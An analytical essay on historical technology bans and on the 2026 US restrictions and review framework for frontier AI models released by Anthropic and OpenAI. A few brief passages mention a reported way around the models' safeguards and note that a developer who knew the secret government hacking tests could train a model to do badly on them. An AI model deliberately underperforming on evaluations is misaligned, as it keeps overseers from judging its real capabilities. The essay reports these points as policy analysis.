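Safety rules also explain only part of the increase in nuclear construction costs. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) attributed 72% of the increase between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs such as engineering and supervision. Some of these costs came from work that regulators required, and some from poor management or slow construction. Lovering and colleagues found that costs in South Korea fell by about half between the early 1970s and 2008. Korea had safety rules too, but one state-owned utility built the same designs repeatedly. That utility also supplied the cost figures, and critics pointed out that no independent body had audited them.

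Regulation can also raise costs indirectly, because companies that build fewer plants learn less about how to build them. Suppose each doubling of the number of plants cuts the cost of the next one by 20%. Going from 10 plants to 80 would then cut the cost of a new plant by about half (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), and a country that stopped at 10 would miss that saving. Korzekwa thinks American nuclear power lost much of this benefit after about 1970.

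AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* suggests that people in 1978 would have been surprised to hear that the United States would build no new nuclear plants until 2023, apart from those already started. After 1973, American electricity demand grew much more slowly, interest rates rose sharply and coal was cheap. Utilities were cancelling orders even before Three Mile Island. Regulation probably made a bad market worse, but it doesn't explain the whole 45-year gap. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that some countries give up billions or tens of billions of dollars a year by resisting nuclear power, and lose thousands or tens of thousands of lives.

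The European Union has long delayed genetically modified crops. American farmers began planting them widely in 1996, and they now cover more than 90% of the country's maize, soya and cotton land. The European Union approved no new ones from 1998 to 2004, and in 2006 a World Trade Organization panel ruled that this had caused undue delay. European farmers still grow only one modified crop, a type of maize, mostly in Spain.

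*The Impact of the EU Regulatory Constraint of Transgenic Crops on Farm Income* (Park et al., 2011) estimated that the restrictions cost European farmers between €443 million and €929 million a year. It applied the gains that farmers had made elsewhere to the European land where modified crops would be useful. This assumes that Europeans would buy the harvest, although many supermarkets had promised not to sell such food. Europe also imports millions of tonnes of modified soya for animal feed, so the restrictions affect its farmers more than its food supply.

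American regulators have also been slow at times. AquaBounty first approached the Food and Drug Administration about a fast-growing, genetically modified salmon in the 1990s but did not receive approval until 2015. The approval changed little because fish farmers already had ordinary salmon and some shops refused to sell the new kind.

In 1973 the United States banned civilian aircraft from flying faster than sound over land, because of the loud boom this makes. The government had tested public tolerance in 1964 by flying military jets over Oklahoma City for six months, and about a quarter of residents said they could not learn to live with the booms. The ban has lasted for more than half a century, though in June 2025 Trump ordered the Federal Aviation Administration to replace it with a noise standard. That January, a test aircraft built by the American company Boom Supersonic had broken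 the sound barrier without a boom reaching the ground.

No one has a good estimate of when supersonic travel would have become common without the ban. Congress stopped paying for an American supersonic airliner in 1971, two years before the ban. The Anglo-French Concorde could still fly at supersonic speed over the Atlantic, but it burned several times as much fuel per passenger as an ordinary jet, and only 14 entered airline service. The Soviet Union allowed its own supersonic airliner to fly over land, but it carried passengers for only about seven months. The ban removed the most valuable American routes and may have discouraged research on quieter designs, but high fuel costs would probably have kept most passengers on slower aircraft anyway.

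### Counting the bans

Kelly searched for every large-scale ban on a technology in the last thousand years and found about 40. He concluded that prohibitions "are in effect postponements" and that they have become shorter as technology changes faster.

Kelly's chart of how long bans lasted includes only bans that have ended, so it omits those still in force, such as bans on cloning people. This distorts the trend, because recent bans would look short even if governments had become no worse at maintaining them. On a chart drawn in 2006, a ban that began in 1990 could appear only if it had lasted less than 16 years, while a ban from 1600 could have lasted four centuries. Some of the longest bars are also doubtful because they represent the Japanese and Chinese cases.

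AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because it would harm others. The organization's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three that its researchers have investigated: nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine.

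In two of these cases, governments were not the main obstacle. One is geoengineering, which would cool the planet, for example by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Korzekwa puts its possible benefits at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and its cost at a thousandth of that. Scientists mostly avoided the subject until Paul Crutzen, a prominent climate scientist, wrote about it in 2006. Within two years, the number of papers on it had grown more than twentyfold. Activists have since helped to stop experiments. *Efficacy of AI Activism* attributes 30–60% of the influence behind the cancellation of one experiment, SCoPEx, to activists, though this is a rough judgement.

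Challenge trials might have brought Covid-19 vaccines more than a month sooner, but ethics boards and medical custom discouraged them. Korzekwa questions how tempting the trials were to vaccine makers. An earlier vaccine would have greatly benefited the public, but Pfizer might have sold about as many doses either way. This uncertainty about who would have gained is, in his view, the biggest reason to doubt that the three cases show strong resistance to temptation.

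Maas has gathered a broader collection of about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need investigation. They include atomic aircraft, a planned Soviet computer network and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that countries undertook or considered. But his list covers many kinds of restraint besides government bans. His essay gives six causes of long delays, and only one is deliberate government policy, for which his example is the disputed Japanese gun ban.

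Maas argues that people underestimate how often restraint succeeds because weapons that were built are much better known than weapons that never were. Suppose governments tried to stop 100 technologies and succeeded with 20. If historians remember half of the failures but only a tenth of the successes, they will list 40 failures and 2 successes. The success rate will appear to be about 5% instead of 20%.

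A search for successes has the opposite problem. If AI Impacts looks only for temptations that people resisted, it will find only successes, however many failures there were. Some apparent successes may also involve technologies that would never have worked. Nobody can use these lists to calculate how often bans succeed, but the lists can still show that restraint is possible and suggest what made it easier.

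### What the lasting cases have in common

Sandberg found that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment, when few people want it, or when one body can decide and enforce the rules. They tend to fail when people badly want the technology or can develop it cheaply and out of sight. The table applies similar tests to several technologies, and its entries are rough judgements.

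| Technology | Military value | Easy to detect | Available substitute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-pulse rockets | Low | Yes | Chemical rockets | Nobody built one |
| Human cloning | None | No | Fertility treatment | No confirmed births |
| Supersonic airliners over the US | None | Yes | Ordinary jets | No passenger service |
| Blinding lasers | Some | No | Other weapons | Little interest |
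| Biological weapons | Disputed | No | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Secret programmes |
| Nuclear weapons | Very high | Partly | None as powerful | Nine countries have them |
| Strong encryption | High | No | None | Worldwide use |

How easily outsiders can detect a violation seems to matter less than one might expect. A fertility clinic could attempt human cloning without anyone outside noticing, yet there are no confirmed births of cloned humans. The availability of a substitute fits the results better, because a government gives up little when people can get most of the benefit another way. Restrictions are also easier to impose when there are few producers. A handful of electronics companies made digital audio tape recorders, so the music industry could restrict what consumers copied with them.

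Even a ban on something easy to make can last if people have a substitute. According to Sandberg, Canada prohibited margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely to please dairy farmers. Canadians could buy butter instead. Other countries kept making margarine, so the ban had little effect on the technology.

*Can a technology really be stopped?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that the long record of regulation proves humanity could stop dangerous AI, and cites rules on drugs, housing, nuclear power and hairdressing. But most of these rules limit who may sell or use something, and few forbid research. Sandberg thinks legitimate research and business are easier to restrain than a technology itself, because scientists and companies usually obey the law, while criminals and hostile armies may not.

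AI has few of the features in the table that favoured restraint. Maas points out that governments found it easier to abandon technologies that one institution controlled, or that took many years to develop and earned nothing in the meantime. AI already earns money, and many companies develop it. The largest AI data centres are visible, but Korzekwa warns that an inspector may be unable to tell whether one is training a new AI model or updating a search engine. He also notes that a partial ban can make nuclear power safer, since half as many plants produce about half as much waste, while a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world.

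## How did the US government gain a say over AI releases in 2026?

In June 2026 the US government forced two AI models off the market and held back a third from most customers. Each restriction lasted less than three weeks. Ten days before the first restriction, President Trump had signed an order that made government review of new models voluntary. Officials used an export law to enforce the first restriction and obtained the second through a request.

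### From Mythos to a voluntary review

In April Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was very good at finding software flaws that hackers could use to attack critical computer networks, and it gave the model only to a few partners. David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on technology, recalled that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came to Washington and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon" (O'Brien 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

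The administration had until then dismissed most calls for AI safety rules. By early May it was considering whether to make the Pentagon test the models that federal, state and local governments use, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Trump was due to sign a broader order on 21 May but cancelled the signing because he disliked the text. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*. The draft had given the government 90 days to review a model. The final version cut this to 30, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

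Trump signed that version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. Under the order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the NSA decides which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. Officials had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with three parts:

- A developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered.
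- It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
- It can work with the government to choose those partners.

The 30 days come before the first outside partners receive the model, so the public could wait longer. News reports often incorrectly described the period as a wait before public release.

The order also provides that nothing in its section on model releases authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". According to Axios, Sacks secured this protection because he feared the biggest AI companies would turn a licensing system to their own advantage. But the protection applies only to that section, and another clause preserves every power that government departments already have by law. The Commerce Department could therefore use its export powers against an AI company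 without breaking the order. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic unveiled two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a few days before 12 June. Amazon, an Anthropic partner and investor, then warned the administration that it had found a way around the models' safeguards. The government ran its own tests. An official told Axios that the administration had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release.

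Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, then sent Amodei an is-informed letter, the same kind of order Nvidia received in 2022. Axios' *Scoop*, published that day, reported that the letter required a licence before anyone outside the United States, or any foreigner inside it, could use either model. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees too. Anthropic said it couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

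The rule was about foreigners, but it also stopped sales to Americans, because a company with millions of users can't check each one's citizenship overnight. This seems to have been the intention. According to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei phoned Lutnick that night after realising that the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

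Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had already fixed the problem. The NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, disagreed and asked for further changes. Anthropic already had an agreement to let the Center test its models before release, but that cooperation hadn't protected it. Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, worked with government specialists to review, line by line, how the models behaved under stress.

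On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to approved American partners that run or defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed offline until 1 July, 19 days after the letter, when the government allowed both models to return.

The administration had a plausible reason to act quickly. An official told Axios that Mythos had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own computer systems, which might take a few weeks. A short delay makes sense if defenders use it to fix the flaws a model could find. But cybersecurity experts wrote in an open letter that other leading models had the same weakness Amazon had reported. If so, removing two models protected people only to the extent that those two were better at hacking than the models still on sale.

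### Why lawyers called the letter novel

The Commerce Department based the letter on two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the department set temporary controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The other, in its export regulations, lets it require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in countries such as China or Russia.

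The law firm Mayer Brown explained in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) why both were an awkward fit. Export law covers "technology", defined as information necessary to develop, produce or use something else. Plans for a missile engine easily fit this definition because they are needed to make the engine. The letter didn't identify what Fable or Mythos was necessary for. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had covered the parameters of some models, but Commerce had never treated a whole model as controlled technology.

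The letter also treated using a model over the internet as an export. When someone in Toronto asks Fable a question, the answer crosses the border but the model's parameters stay in the data centre. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 Commerce had advised that using software remotely isn't an export if nobody transfers technology or source code. Companies had relied on this advice for years, and it was still on the department's website. Congress was also considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give Commerce authority over remote access. Mayer Brown takes this as a sign that the department didn't already have that authority. The bill is reasonable evidence of this but not proof, since legislators sometimes pass a law to settle a doubt.

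The third difficulty was that the letter required a licence for every foreigner, while the rule on military intelligence applies only to particular countries. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but it found no precedent for using that worry to restrict all other foreigners.

If the department's reading of the law is right, the law could apply to many other companies. A firm that sells an online tool for finding software flaws might need licences for its foreign customers, and perhaps its foreign engineers. Mayer Brown also suggested a narrower reading, in which Commerce was concerned only with what these models could help an attacker do. The department could reduce the uncertainty by publishing technical thresholds, so developers would know in advance which models it considered dangerous.

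Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, asked a court to cancel the letter, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded the powers Congress gave it. Fable's return on 1 July probably weakened the case, because American courts generally don't rule on a restriction that has ended. Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic lost their free-speech challenge to a secrecy order for that reason. If the court dismissed Legion's case for the same reason, Commerce would still be free to send another such letter.

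### A request to OpenAI

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Instead, two White House bodies, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the office that handles science policy, told the company they wanted it to start with a small set of partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

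Officials reportedly considered GPT-5.6 about as capable as the models they had just restricted. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the government was approving customers one by one, according to NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026). OpenAI complied but said publicly that it didn't want this to become "the long-term default". It also argued that keeping the best tools from defenders would leave critical infrastructure more exposed.

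A request to OpenAI was enough, without a legal order, because OpenAI had watched its main rival, Anthropic, lose two products overnight and had reason to think the same could happen to GPT-5.6. The request also left OpenAI with less to challenge in court than Anthropic had. On 8 July the administration approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6.

Some of Trump's allies disliked the new approach. Sacks wrote that Trump had been right a year earlier to want to win the AI race through innovation, and that the country would abandon that strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

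The government's role soon extended to future models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen who got early access to their most powerful models. In July, CNBC reported that the administration was now deciding which companies and other organisations could have them, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't approve private companies' releases. Both accounts could be accurate, since the government could choose a model's first users without formally approving its release. But the official's denial is hard to reconcile with events in June, when neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could sell its newest model freely until officials agreed.

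### A framework the public can't read

The administration finished its review framework around the end of July and decided not to publish it. Most of what outsiders know comes from attendees of White House meetings about it, who spoke to Axios for *Scoop* (2026), published on 4 August. They said the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. Companies with less advanced models appeared likely to be exempt.

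During the 30-day review, the company has to keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and record in detail who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part, so no single office is responsible for the result. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. This lets testers see almost the same product that customers will get, but a company that has already finished its own work has to wait for the review to end.

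The framework also explicitly leaves open-weight models unrestricted after their release. This weakens the security case for reviewing closed models, because review protects defenders only until open-weight models catch up.

The NSA has a central role in the review and wants a larger one. In August, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the agency's deputy director didn't disclose which companies were taking part. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described companies that wanted to become trusted partners but didn't know how the government chose partners.

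Foreign governments have lost some access too. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to British testers until American systems were secure, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Britain has one of the most experienced government teams for testing AI, so the request probably reduced the expertise available to find problems before release.

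On 7 August, Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, requested the text of the framework under freedom of information law, along with the names of the trusted partners and documents showing what legal authority the government was relying on. It then sued. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists among them a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government had reached an agreement with the nonprofit in September, before refusing to release the key documents.

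The government has a good reason to keep some of this secret. If the hacking tests were public, a foreign intelligence service could learn which attacks American officials fear most, and a developer could train a model to do badly on the tests. Those risks don't justify secrecy about the deadlines for a decision, the rules for choosing partners or the way to appeal a refusal.

### The September accord

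On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. Amazon, whose warning led to the June letter, did not sign. At the announcement, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

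The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported. It had no deadlines until 3 December, when officials and the companies agreed on five:

| What each company promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
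| Appoint an auditor from outside the company | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members meet to check that it is complying | 31 January 2027 |

These promises are modest, and the last is only to aim for a meeting. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, release a new model the next day and still keep its promise.

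The accord could matter more later. An auditor's report would give officials the kind of information they had to collect in a hurry in June. A company that ignored a serious warning from its own auditor would also find it harder to resist a government request to delay a release.

### Is this licensing?

Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, thinks the administration now runs a licensing system but calls it voluntary. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he argued that no single step amounted to licensing but that together they did. The government sets the standards for models and decides who gets them early and when the public can have them. Companies also know from Anthropic's experience what may happen if they refuse.

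The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, had reached a similar conclusion earlier. Its *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the GPT-5.6 restriction, says its author predicted when the June order was signed that the order would create a system of involuntary approval. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, objected mainly to the lack of preparation. He told Politico, in remarks reprinted by PYMNTS, that the government had hired too few experts and was using an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" to decide what to approve.

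The administration has replied that participation is voluntary and that it does not approve releases. On paper this is correct, since a company that refuses a review does not break any law. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, called the June order a "common-sense approach" that balanced innovation and security.

But a company deciding whether to refuse a review will compare the likely losses. Suppose a review delays a release by 30 days, and refusing one might bring a 60-day ban. If the chance of a ban is above one half, the company loses less time on average by accepting the review. A ban after launch also does more harm per day than a delay before it, because customers have already started to rely on the product. The threat of a ban could therefore keep companies in the programme even if they thought one was fairly unlikely.

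For the most capable closed models, the system works much like licensing. It covers few developers, leaves open-weight models alone and has so far publicly cleared models within weeks. But it gives companies less protection than ordinary licensing, where applicants can read the rules, receive a written decision and appeal against it. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) lists some basic facts that were still missing months later, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing them with foreign governments.

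Secrecy also makes favouritism easier. Conner imagined an administration that gave one political party early access to a model before an election, or that delayed a company's release to help a competitor in which the president's family had invested. He offered no evidence that either had happened. He pointed out that the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February and was trying to designate it a "supply chain risk". That dispute gives some reason to suspect that a grudge was behind the June letter. The restriction on OpenAI two weeks later is evidence against a grudge being the whole explanation, because OpenAI had signed a contract with the same department.

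Conner accepted that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He wanted Congress to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a dangerous model, with public disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision. He therefore agrees with the administration that the government sometimes needs to stop a release, but they disagree about who should write the rules and whether anyone else can check how officials use them.

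On 6 December Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had rejected or pulled back several models. If the report is accurate, the White House's claim that it approves no releases is wrong in practice, and the government has intervened more often than the public events of June and July suggest.

### How much time the restrictions cost

The restrictions delayed public access to the best models by two or three weeks. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined scale of many benchmarks, had been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, two weeks is about half a point of progress (14 × 14/365 ≈ 0.54).

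| Case | Length | Progress in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, until approved partners could use it | 14 days | 0.5 points |
| Fable 5, until it returned | 19 days | 0.7 points |
| GPT-5.6, until officials approved a broad launch | 12 days | 0.5 points |
| A full 30-day review | 30 days | 1.2 points |

The three delays overlapped, so they shouldn't be added together. The first restriction began on 12 June and the last ended on 8 July, a span of 26 days, or about one point of progress.

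Even this probably overstates the effect on the technology itself. The government stopped companies from selling finished models but didn't tell them to stop training new ones, so Anthropic and OpenAI could keep working on the next model while officials examined the last. In the terms used for earlier technologies, the government restricted access and briefly delayed public release. These measures did much less to slow invention, unlike the reported pause in cryptography research later in the year.

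The June letter interfered with some development, because Anthropic's foreign employees couldn't legally use the two models without a licence. For Mythos 5, this restriction lasted until Lutnick's second letter. The August framework's limits on employee access could have a similar effect on every covered model. These limits matter most when engineers use one model to help build its successor.

Suppose a company finishes a new model every 60 days, and each model then spends 30 days in review. If work on the next model continues during the review, the public gets each model 30 days late, but the company still releases about six a year. If the engineers can't start on the next model until they have full use of the one under review, each cycle takes 90 days, and the company makes only about four models a year. In that case, a review that officials designed to delay release also slows development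 by a third.

Real companies would probably lose less than that, since their engineers can use older models and do much of their work without the newest one. Reviews may also take less than 30 days. But the example shows why a limit on employees' access could eventually matter more than the June shutdown.

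## Do governments want to stop powerful AI or to own it?

Some people think a state will rarely suppress a technology that could decide a war, because it would rather take it over. When the US government forced two of Anthropic's models off the market, the ban on its own might have suggested that the government wanted to stop powerful AI. But a week earlier, President Trump had ordered American military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster.

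Radio is an early example. When the United States entered the First World War in 1917, the Navy took over most of the country's radio stations and shut down the amateur ones. It also protected manufacturers from patent lawsuits so they could use one another's inventions, which probably sped up progress. After the war the Navy wanted to keep its monopoly, but Congress refused.

### A government project by 2028?

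In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of a government takeover of AI. In "The Project", chapter IV of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the United States would have "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He expected officials to do little until something frightened them, such as an AI that could hack critical systems by itself. The leading companies would then merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

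Aschenbrenner argued that no private company could keep Chinese spies out without help from American intelligence agencies. He also thought it reckless to let a chief executive command what might become the world's most powerful weapon. His model was the Manhattan Project, which began in earnest only in late 1941, more than two years after Albert Einstein warned President Franklin Roosevelt about atomic bombs.

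But in 1941 there was no atomic industry to take over. Investors valued Anthropic alone at $965 billion in 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The US Constitution requires the government to pay fairly for property it takes, so buying that one company would have cost roughly thirty times what the Manhattan Project cost in today's money. The president would also need Congress to authorize the seizure. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Harry Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because no law allowed it.

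Aschenbrenner didn't think the government had to own the AI companies. He suggested they might work with the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. A milder forecast is that the companies stay private while officials gain control step by step, through contracts, security clearances and export licences. This forecast is more plausible than a second Manhattan Project, but it is hard to test because almost any new rule seems to confirm it.

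Part of what Aschenbrenner forecast had happened by December 2026. Anthropic's tests found that Mythos could discover flaws in every operating system and web browser, according to *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (Forrest, 2026), and officials were alarmed. But the companies had not merged and Congress had not voted trillions for a national project, though the forecast had two more years to run. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) notes that a commission advising Congress on China had formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI", but warns that such a project would be hard to set up and secure.

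Some people want the government to take over AI companies for reasons unrelated to war. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes using the companies' models for the public good instead of profit. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) objects to letting oligarchs control what it calls a weapon of mass destruction. *Against Aschenbrenner* instead argues that describing AI as a matter of national survival makes a dangerous military contest more likely. That is a reason to dislike the forecast, but the forecast is more likely to come true if officials come to believe it.

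### An order to adopt AI faster

On 5 June, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directs the military and the intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff "without delay". It gives them 120 days to speed up purchasing and close the "capability gap" between the AI the public can use and the AI they use.

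The memorandum also requires that no company be able to disable, weaken or secretly change an AI system that American forces depend on. Where the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency that can't do without such a company may keep using it for up to a year.

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described the memorandum as putting speed of adoption ahead of careful governance. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, read it together with the 2 June order on model reviews and saw in them a "more cautious, custodial stance". Both descriptions fit if the government wants to move quickly itself while watching everyone else more closely.

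### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began because the Pentagon wanted to use the company's AI models in more ways than the company would allow. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to pay the company up to $200 million over two years. That autumn it demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses" of Claude, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but still refused to allow Claude's use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

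On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and gave him three days to agree to provide it without the restrictions. If Amodei refused, Hegseth said, the Pentagon would label Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage the military. Or it might force Anthropic to comply under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Hegseth was threatening to treat the same company either as a danger to the country or as essential to it.

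Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the legality of using the act would depend on what the government demanded. Presidents have often used the act to put military orders ahead of civilian ones. Ordering a company to retrain a model to do work the company objects to would be much more unusual.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even on unrelated work. But the Pentagon kept negotiating with Anthropic afterwards and told it "we are very close here".

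The Pentagon relied on two laws, and courts have reached different results on each. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it for defence work. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

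The California court found that Anthropic cannot access Claude once it is running on a national security system, so the company couldn't easily sabotage a model already in use. The appeals court thought it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that Anthropic might "manipulate Claude's design", which could happen when the company trains a new version. Even if the appeals court is right, the Pentagon feared losing the use of a powerful model, and it didn't ask Anthropic to make Claude less capable.

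Other officials kept using Anthropic's technology. In April Axios reported that the NSA, part of the Defense Department, was using Mythos despite the label. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, ruled out Anthropic as a supplier but called Mythos a "national security moment", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CTO Says Anthropic Won't Be DOD Vendor*.

Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* described one group of officials phasing out Anthropic's models while another tried to give agencies more access to them. The White House also opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos from about 50 companies to 120. It mainly cited security, but also worried that Anthropic wouldn't have enough computing power left for government customers, which Anthropic denied. This second concern was about the government getting priority as a customer, rather than about public safety.

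### The government as customer and shareholder

The government can also influence AI companies through what it buys. Tillipman (2026), in *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer*, explains how this could make the voluntary review of new models compulsory in practice. An agency might first score bidders higher if their models have been reviewed, and later reject those whose models haven't. The security programme for cloud services developed similarly. It began as guidance to agencies and became a practical requirement for selling to them, and Congress later wrote it into law.

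These conditions can reach an AI developer that never signs a government contract. If an accounting firm uses an AI model in its work for the Army, the Army can set conditions for the model and the firm can pass them on to the developer.

Anthropic's case suggests that this power is considerable but limited. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, which is little for a company of Anthropic's size. The ban on dealing with contractors was a much bigger threat, but Anthropic didn't give in, even though it told the appeals court that the ban could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts.

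On the day he signed NSPM-11, Trump also said the government might take shares in AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*. Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing critic of the industry, had argued for something similar days earlier. In July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was reportedly suggesting that leading AI companies give the country a 5% stake (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). The government had already acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025.

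A 5% stake in Anthropic would have been worth about $48 billion at the $965 billion valuation. If a new restriction cut the company's value by a tenth, the government would lose about $5 billion on its shares, less than 0.1% of its annual spending. A stake that small would give officials a slight reason to favour growth, but it wouldn't stop them from restricting a model they thought dangerous.

### Keeping the states from regulating

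The Trump administration has also tried to prevent American states from regulating AI. Its allies in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. In spring 2026, officials pressed Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon bills on AI safety and transparency, according to Platformer.

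The administration's opposition to state AI laws is fairly good evidence that it doesn't want a general slowdown, because if it did, it could have let the states slow AI and take the blame. It may also want to be the only regulator, since it was preparing its own review of new models at about the same time.

Trump's remarks on AI rules in November 2026 were mixed. Early in the month Reuters quoted him saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". He may accept rules until they start to erode the country's lead.

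### Pressure to slow down

American voters are more cautious than their president. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology think tank, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. Only 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. In a poll that autumn by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, 64% of adults thought superhuman AI should not be built until it was proven safe, or should never be built.

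Both surveys came before Mythos and the other events of 2026. They also asked about a slowdown without saying what people might have to give up for it, and they don't show how many people would change their vote over AI.

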